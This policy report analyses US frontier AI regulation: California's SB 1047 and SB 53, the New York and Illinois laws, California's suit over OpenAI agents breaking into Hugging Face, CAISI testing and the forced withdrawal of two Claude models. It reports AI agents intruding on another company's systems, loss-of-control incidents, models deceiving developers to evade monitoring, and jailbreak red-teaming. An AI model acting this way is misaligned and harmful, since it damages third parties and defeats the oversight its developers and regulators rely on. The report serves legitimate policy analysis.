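SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, the developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent such harm and prohibited them from releasing a model if the risk of it was unreasonable.

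An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. If a breach caused injury or damage, or posed an imminent threat to the public, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. That maximum would have been more than $10 million for any model the bill covered.

The bill's shutdown duty was among its most controversial parts and went well beyond anything EU negotiators considered for the AI Act, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The bill also placed duties on companies that rent out computing power.

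Supporters, among them the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wanted the law to bind the leading companies because their existing promises to test for such dangers were unenforceable and might not survive commercial pressure. The opponents included OpenAI, Google and Meta. Critics objected that the bill regulated a technology rather than its harmful uses, and that developers couldn't know in advance what a court would consider reasonable care. Developers of open-weight models also objected that a stranger could retrain a published model to do things its developer had never seen it do. Late amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, but the duty of care still extended to some modified versions.

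Uncertainty about what counts as reasonable care is common in American law, and car makers operate under it. It was a bigger problem for AI developers because in 2024 there was no agreement on which tests a careful developer should run.

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if nobody used it in a risky setting. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), published by the industry association CCIA, summarises his concern as being that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk.

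The first reason implies that the bill covered too little, and the second that it covered too much. SB 53 has the same computing threshold and also applies regardless of where people use the model, so neither reason fully explains why Newsom signed it and vetoed the earlier bill. The two bills differ more in what they require of developers above the threshold.

### From a duty of care to disclosure

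After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from experts, who in June 2025 recommended more transparency and testing by outsiders. Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, revised SB 53 a month later to focus on disclosure, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report may have encouraged him to do so. According to CSIS, legislators in July also added a duty to hire an outside evaluator but removed it from the final text. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a wider shift in state bills from liability to transparency, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047.

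SB 53 has no general duty of care, no ban on releasing a dangerous model and no shutdown duty. Its opening section states that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the Act doesn't let the state sue a developer for failing to do so.

California put this lighter approach into force quickly. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Unlike the EU, California didn't have to wait for technical standards, because the law leaves each developer to write its own.

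### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Act, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training by the same developer. Ten thousand chips each performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to do that much. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

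Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model providing expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

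| Duty | Who | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review every year; publish important changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a basic report on a new model, with its intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | By the time of release |
| Add summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Large developers | By the time of release |
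| Send the state a summary of risks from using models inside the company | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The framework must address ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased model weights. The framework must also explain how the developer decides that an updated model is different enough to need a new report. California leaves that decision to the developer, whereas Commission guidelines will help settle the equivalent question in the EU, and the FDA approves a device maker's answer in advance.

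Nobody reviews the report before release, so the state can't fall behind on reviews when new versions appear often. Developers can meet the requirement with the system card that many already publish with a new model, if it contains the required information. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. A developer might therefore not have to report that its model broke into another company's computers if nobody was injured. Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) and are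 exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the legislature and governor will receive an anonymised summary every year.

Whistleblower protection gives the state another source of information. A developer may not punish employees who work on these risks for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger, or about a breach of the Act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who made the report every month and inform directors every quarter. An older California law also protects other employees who report a breach of SB 53, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). That matters because an engineer outside the safety team may be the first to notice that a promised test never took place.

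### Broken promises and weak promises

Suppose a large developer's framework promises outside biologists three weeks with every new model before release, but the developer gives them four days because a competitor is about to launch. This breaks the framework, whose commitments are legally binding, as Kodama and Chen explain. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

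The Act doesn't define how to count violations, so a court would have to decide whether the shortened test was one breach or several. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that qualifies as large. The model could also stay on sale, because SB 53 itself provides only a fine for these breaches. The attorney general would need to use another law to stop the release.

A second developer writes only that it "may consult outside experts where appropriate". That sentence arguably meets the Act's requirement that developers describe their approach to outside testing. If the developer then releases a model that no outsider has tested, it has still followed its framework. The state could sue if the framework omitted outside testing altogether, but it has no power to reject a weak framework, demand a stricter danger threshold or order a test.

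Specific promises therefore expose a developer to a risk of fines that vague promises almost entirely avoid. The first developer could also replace "three weeks" with "adequate time". It would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, but the model might already be on sale by then. Public embarrassment may still discourage this, since journalists, customers and rivals can compare the two versions. But SB 53 does much more to stop companies from secretly abandoning their promises than to make them promise enough.

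A smaller gap is that SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers, even though frontier developers below the revenue threshold must publish basic reports and report incidents. A well-funded start-up with a powerful model and few sales could ignore these duties without risking the law's fines.

### How the New York and Illinois laws differ

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. Amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it closer to SB 53, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Both laws use California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois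 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) list the main differences.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules in the Act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
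| Main agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

New York's greatest advantage over California may be its new office, which can make rules. KPMG lists updating the law's definitions among the office's tasks. California's Department of Technology must assess every year whether the definitions, including the computing threshold, still fit, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. New York also requires more detailed frameworks, according to Kodama and Chen. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the state's legislators dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protection included in earlier drafts.

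Illinois restored the audit that California and New York had dropped. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the findings. The auditor must meet rules on competence and conflicts of interest. An audit would expose a developer that promised three weeks of testing and did four days, but it would do little about one that promised almost nothing, because the auditor checks compliance with the framework requirements and doesn't certify that a model is safe. In a rule that resembles licensing, Illinois also forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model without a current statement on file disclosing who owns the company.

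*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. OpenAI, which fought SB 1047, has endorsed the three-state model as the basis of a national standard and calls the process "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere.

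One reason for this acceptance is that the laws require little that is new. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed while those that mirrored existing industry practice passed. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily. The laws probably do more to hold careless or newer companies to the leading developers' practices than to change those practices.

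### California's suit against OpenAI

No fine under SB 53 appears to have been made public yet. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, whose AI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July. But the suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, which is the penalty under the Unfair Competition Law and far below SB 53's maximum.

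The state accuses OpenAI of carelessness and deception. California Attorney General Bonta alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office's announcement of the suit, that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 to the public.

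OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. It said it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta had good reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53 penalizes developers for violating their own safety frameworks, failing to file required reports or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but not for careless testing as such. The attack on Hugging Face also may not meet its definition of a reportable incident. Under the older laws, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from unlawful practices. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and California courts have long allowed plaintiffs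 to sue under it over breaches of other statutes.

The fines could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. They would total about $265,000 if it counted each of the roughly 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation by each defendant, but courts in consumer cases have sometimes counted every customer who was misled. The nuisance claim is less certain, since OpenAI can argue that an attack on one company did not interfere with a right the whole community shares.

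The suit gives some support to the argument in *Law Proofing the Future* that old, general laws can deal with new technology. Bonta is using such laws to ask a court for much of the duty of care that legislators left out of SB 53. But he could act only after an attack had happened. He sued four months after it, and a final judgment may take years.

### Trusting developers and checking them

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put SB 53 into practice, gives the most developed defence of the law. It presents SB 53 as a way to ease a version of Collingridge's dilemma by producing evidence about the risks. Developers have most of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the results, while public bodies check their claims. Legislators can then use what the state has learned to write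 later laws.

This is a sensible answer to the lack of agreed tests, which would have made SB 1047 hard to apply. If ten frameworks set different danger thresholds, officials can compare them and see which were crossed before an incident.

The objection is that developers assess themselves. A developer chooses the threshold, designs the test, judges the result and writes the public summary. Even honest staff may interpret a borderline result generously when a launch is due. The developer can skip outside testing if it says so. The state sees only what the developer sends or an employee reveals.

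The objection is strongest against the "verify" half of the slogan. Under SB 53, the OES receives reports but has no right to enter a laboratory, test a model or demand the raw results. In the OpenAI case, the gap between 80 incidents and 27 emerged in an investigation that followed a public scandal, and Bonta's office relied on a subpoena. Singer and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They call the law a first step and write that California will need more capacity to evaluate models and fuller reports of serious incidents. One of their report's writers now works for Anthropic and another for the OES.

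### The bills of December 2026

California legislators responded to such criticism on the first day of their new session in December 2026 with two bills that would go far beyond disclosure (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). Bonta sponsors both bills with two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, which were also among the sponsors of SB 53 (California Legislature, 2025).

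The first is Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1), by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would require large developers to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally or releasing it, and evaluators assigned by the state would oversee this work. They should be more independent than auditors in Illinois, who are hired by the developer and may hope to be hired again. The bill would also let the OES issue emergency orders suspending a model's training, use or release.

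In its study of state laws up to June 2026, CSIS concluded that shutdown provisions were losing support. Six months later, AB 1 revived the idea. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, whereas AB 1 would let an agency order a shutdown. The bill's practical effect will depend largely on how long the evaluators may take and whether every updated version needs a new evaluation. If every update does, California could face the kind of queue that the FDA's change control plans are meant to prevent.

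SB 27, by State Senator Josh Becker, concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building better AI systems. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project thinks this could fully begin in 2027. Under the bill, developers would report every month how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and independent reviewers would verify the figures. The OES could limit the computing power used for frontier research, require a minimum share for reducing risks, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research.

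A rule that applies only at release would not cover this danger, because a company could use a self-improving model for months without selling it. But the categories in SB 27 may be hard to enforce. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product, so a developer could classify that work as either risk reduction or ordinary research.

Neither bill is law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so if the legislature passes them, his successor will decide whether to sign.

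### A federal law that would override the states

Congress could stop California from enforcing its law before the state has finished testing it. A discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Nobody had formally introduced the draft when California's new session began.

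Supporters of a single national law want to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that such patchworks have been costly and confusing for other digital technologies. The argument is currently weak for frontier models because the three state laws share their thresholds and most of their duties. It would become much stronger if California passed AB 1 and other states did not.

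Although the federal draft is partly deregulatory, the GW Regulatory Studies Center says it would require assessment by an independent third party, which SB 53 does not. A developer in California might therefore face more outside scrutiny under the federal law than it does now, though probably less than under AB 1. Congress is unlikely to go as far as AB 1 soon. As Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, any bill would have to survive the veto of a president whose administration wants light regulation.

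As drafted, the bar would probably suspend SB 53 and block AB 1 and SB 27, because all three are aimed at the development of AI models. California's suit against OpenAI might well survive, since the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law apply to every kind of business.

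## US federal pre-release testing and the forced withdrawal of two Claude models

While Congress debates whether to override the states, a federal office already tests frontier models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's NIST, works by agreement with developers and has no power to block a release. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to make Anthropic withdraw two Claude models, one of which had been on sale for three days.

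### What CAISI tests

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, explains that these agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to work closely with Britain's AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Almost two years after the first agreements, three more companies, including Microsoft, signed similar ones, according to a news report reposted by longform.social.

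Tests of this kind can measure a model's capabilities and its safeguards. A capability test measures what the model could do for an attacker if it had no safeguards, such as finding unknown flaws in software. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to make the model do what its developer trained it to refuse. The testers play the attacker, which the industry calls red-teaming, and look for a "jailbreak", a way around the refusals. A universal jailbreak, which opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities, is a much bigger problem than one that works only for a single narrow request.

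Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of its model Fable 5 in the weeks before release. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. This is decent evidence that one was hard to find, but it can't prove that none exists, and Anthropic thought that somebody would probably find one eventually.

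The Congressional Research Service notes that the first agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer. Outsiders therefore have little way to check which models CAISI examined, for how long, or what it found.

### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It allows the government up to 30 days with a new model. An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. The White House called off that draft's signing in May because Trump worried that it would make American companies lose their lead over China. Some officials had publicly talked of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, but both versions ruled that out.

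The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for the hacking abilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early. The order expressly does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

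In the text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although news reports usually described them as coming before public release. If a developer gave its partners a month's head start, the government could have the model two months before the public did.

The order covers models based on what they can do, whereas California's rule is based on the computing power used to train them. A test of ability suits a fast-changing technology better because it still covers a model that becomes dangerous through better training methods rather than more computing power. But the threshold is classified, so a developer has to ask the NSA whether its model is covered, and nobody outside can check whether the agency treats all developers alike. The benchmarks also measure only hacking ability, so the framework would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping to make a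 pathogen.

The Congressional Research Service also warns that important developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. The order came with no new money, and it would collect sensitive details of many models in federal systems that hackers may target. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nonetheless regards the order as only "voluntary in form", because it sets up a significant system for reviewing models before release.

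### Eighteen days in June

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Weeks before 9 June | The US government and others test Fable 5's safeguards |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic shuts both down worldwide |
| 26 June | The department lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the restrictions on both models |
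| 1 July | Anthropic starts to restore access |

Anthropic had first worried officials in April, when it limited the release of Mythos Preview because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was the weaker, public version of the later Mythos 5, with added safeguards against its use for hacking. The company and the government were already on bad terms. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had put the company on a national security blacklist in response.

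A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Such approval could only have been informal, since no law required it. Three days after the launch, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

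Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of American companies and agencies, but only for Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Releasing the stronger model first makes sense if the department cared mainly about who was using the models, because it could approve Mythos's users by name, while anybody could sign up for Fable. On 30 June the department removed the controls on both models, as Willison (2026) records from Anthropic's announcement.

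The episode shows how quickly a government can stop a model that people use through its developer's service. Customers lost access the same day the developer received a single letter. California's SB 53, by comparison, provides only for fines. A letter to the developer would not stop an open-weight model, which users run on their own computers.

### A power made for exports

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, in the export regulations, lets officials inform a single company that it needs a licence because its product might reach the military intelligence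 services of countries such as China and Russia. This notice, which lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, needs no published rule and takes effect at once.

Mayer Brown's lawyers doubt that these powers extend that far. When someone in Toronto queries a model on an American server, only the answer crosses the border. The department itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. The lawyers also found no precedent for using a provision about particular countries to restrict every foreign person.

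Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions, even though they cross borders as files that nobody can recall. Oddly, the Commerce Department instead applied its export powers to models that had never left the country.

In a letter of 18 June, a bipartisan group of four House members also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act prescribes for emerging technologies (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary.

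Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's legal powers. The department lifted the controls soon afterwards, so a court may never rule on that argument.

### Two accounts and no standard

According to the administration, Amazon raised concerns about a jailbreak and Anthropic failed to respond seriously (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). Lutnick's letter instead cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Semafor reported another concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China. Kessler denied that the order "was based on a phone call". He said the government had made its own assessment, and named CAISI as the body that does this work.

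Anthropic replied that the letter had given no specific details and that officials had described the evidence only orally. The company had examined the reported technique and considered it narrow. It said the technique had exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that making every developer withdraw models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It still obeyed the order, and repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent procedure set by statute.

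The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic was defending its safeguards, while Lutnick's formal ground was who might get access to the models. A small gap in the safeguards matters more if a hostile intelligence service exploits it. But if that service could get the same help from other available models, withdrawing Claude would achieve little. Commerce published no technical assessment, so outsiders can't tell which side was right about the size of the risk. Some may suspect revenge, given the earlier quarrel. OpenAI's experience is some evidence against that. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6, which the company released on 26 June only to a short list of approved partners.

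The four House members had asked what evidence the department required, whether it had measured other models in the same way, and what would persuade it to lift the order. Lutnick's second letter cited "significant progress" and "appropriate safeguards" but did not explain what Anthropic had changed, and Axios found it unclear how the company had dealt with the government's concerns. Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without further detail. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of permitted users "at any time". Other developers could not have learned from the episode how to avoid the same treatment.

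A standard would have been hard to write. It could not require a model to have no jailbreaks, because Reddie and Anthropic both think no developer can currently achieve this. It would have to specify how much effort a model must withstand and what level of harm it must prevent. For example, it might require that five specialists with 200 hours cannot get the model to produce a working attack on a previously unknown flaw, unless models already on sale would do the same. The figures are debatable, but a developer could test against them before launch, and a court could later check whether the government had applied them.

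### Voluntary testing after the withdrawal

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework required by the June order on time, at the start of August. The framework covers voluntary tests of offensive hacking ability. It is less clear which developers have joined, but Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely participants, since both were already discussing with officials in June how the government should review future models.

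Developers have some reasons to cooperate. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, mentions credibility with national security agencies and a say in who becomes a trusted partner. Since June, developers have also had reason to fear the consequences of not cooperating. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to come forward, Kessler answered that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

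The arrangement is formally voluntary, but that threat gives it some of the force of licensing. It lacks the protections that licensing gives applicants, such as published criteria, a deadline and an appeal. OpenAI called the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 a "short-term step" and, Axios reports, said that government reviews of this kind were not sustainable. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to all.

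The administration added another voluntary measure on 29 September, when the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams and outside auditors, with an independent committee to review the findings. Two weeks earlier, an alliance of advocacy groups had told Senate leaders that such promises reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". Their letter, published by ARI (2026), asked for government-written safety standards and compulsory independent evaluation.

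### Bills that would create a statutory power

Legal doubts about the forced withdrawal in June strengthened the case for legislation. LawAI, a legal research group, says the government relied on questionable powers and gave the company no due process, a serious problem that it thinks Congress should fix as soon as possible. Members of Congress have proposed several responses.

| Proposal | Main provision | Status |
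|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Published safety frameworks, a report with each new model, licensed outside auditors | Discussion draft since June 2026, not introduced |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Similar duties, plus emergency orders to suspend a model | Introduced 23 July 2026, sent to two House committees |
| American AI Security Act | NSA evaluation before release | Introduced 18 September 2026 |
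| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | No release unless the developer takes part in federal testing | Introduced in 2025 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models | Under negotiation in September 2026 |

None of them appears to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

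The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One House Democrat had hoped for a committee vote that month and wanted to add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating their own bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). It would let the government stop a release (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026), and the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

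The momentum then faded. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus in mid-September and that the president still opposed regulation. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill. But by the end of the month, Lau and colleagues report, Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

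The American AI Security Act, introduced by Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D) and Mike Lawler (R), comes closest to making CAISI-style testing compulsory, although the NSA would do the testing. Developers would have to give the NSA full access before release so that it could judge whether a model would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons (Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). Under S. 2938, a developer that released a model without taking part in federal testing would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Both bills seem to make testing compulsory without giving the government the power to block a release.

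The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is by Obernolte and Trahan, the sponsors of the Great American AI Act draft. It has no approval stage, but would require the very largest developers to hire a verification organisation licensed by the government. The organisation would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. Because models change too fast for six-monthly reports alone, it would also have to report within seven days of concluding that new abilities or changes to a model had overturned its earlier findings. It would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it saw an imminent catastrophic risk, and would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete.

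The bill deals less well with its threshold for coverage, 10^26 operations used in training. Officials could raise it but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computing power.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use by emergency order. This procedure addresses much of what went wrong in June.

| | Order of 12 June 2026 | Emergency order under the FRONTIER Act |
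|---|---|---|
| Ground | Possible use by foreign military intelligence | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Reasons | No specific details, according to Anthropic | Stated in the order, with full written findings for a final order |
| Chance to respond first | Disputed | Yes, unless the danger is too urgent |
| Conditions for lifting it | None published | Stated in the order |
| Time limit | None published | 45 days at first, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
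| Review | Private negotiations | A hearing on request, where the Secretary must justify the order |

Lutnick could hardly have met this test on the facts as Anthropic describes them. The bill's threshold for catastrophic risk is as high as SB 53's. If the risk is that a model could help with weapons, that help must also be unavailable to the public from other sources.

The protection has two weak points. First, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until it became final. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so a similar order could end within its first 45 days without any ordinary judicial review. Second, the bill would make emergency orders the federal government's only way to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, but a Secretary who cited another ground, such as espionage, could argue that the export powers were still available.

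A separate House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Two departments might then have overlapping powers over the same model.

### Release by default or hold by default

If Congress makes testing compulsory, it will have to decide what happens when the testers run out of time. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for a federal law that would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release. The developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline, and CAISI could not block the release even if it finished on time. Anthropic proposes a system closer to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of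 a model that fails.

Suppose that five developers each submit six new versions a year, or 30 in total, and that CAISI has the staff for 24 full reviews a year. Under release by default with a 30-day deadline, about six models a year would reach the public before their tests were finished. Under hold by default, no model would be released untested, but the queue would grow by six every year. After one year, a new model would wait three months for its review to start. After two years, it would wait six months, and its developer would probably want to submit a successor by then.

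If CAISI could do 36 reviews a year, the two rules would produce much the same result, apart from delays when several developers submitted at once. The choice matters mainly when the agency is short of staff. Release by default then exposes the public to unreviewed models, while hold by default makes developers and their customers wait. Khan makes roughly this point about OpenAI's plan, writing that the gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

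Each rule also changes how people behave. A developer that is sure of release on day 30 gains by handing over documents late or submitting when the testers are busiest. The FDA's practice of stopping the clock while it waits for answers would help prevent this. An agency that can hold a model indefinitely has little reason to hurry, and officials know that the public will blame them more readily for a disaster than for a delay. A long queue would also tempt them to approve models after superficial tests.

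Money could ease the shortage. The Great American AI Act draft would give CAISI a legal basis and have it certify outside auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and Gizmodo reports that it sets aside $300 million for the centre. Khan notes that with only about five frontier developers, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But more funding would not make up for the lack of established tests. Khan finds no agreed way to measure loss of control or an AI system's ability to improve itself, and considers even the methods for testing hacking and weapons capabilities unsettled. In these areas, a deadline would let through models that nobody knew how to test, while a hold would leave officials to approve or refuse them on judgement alone.

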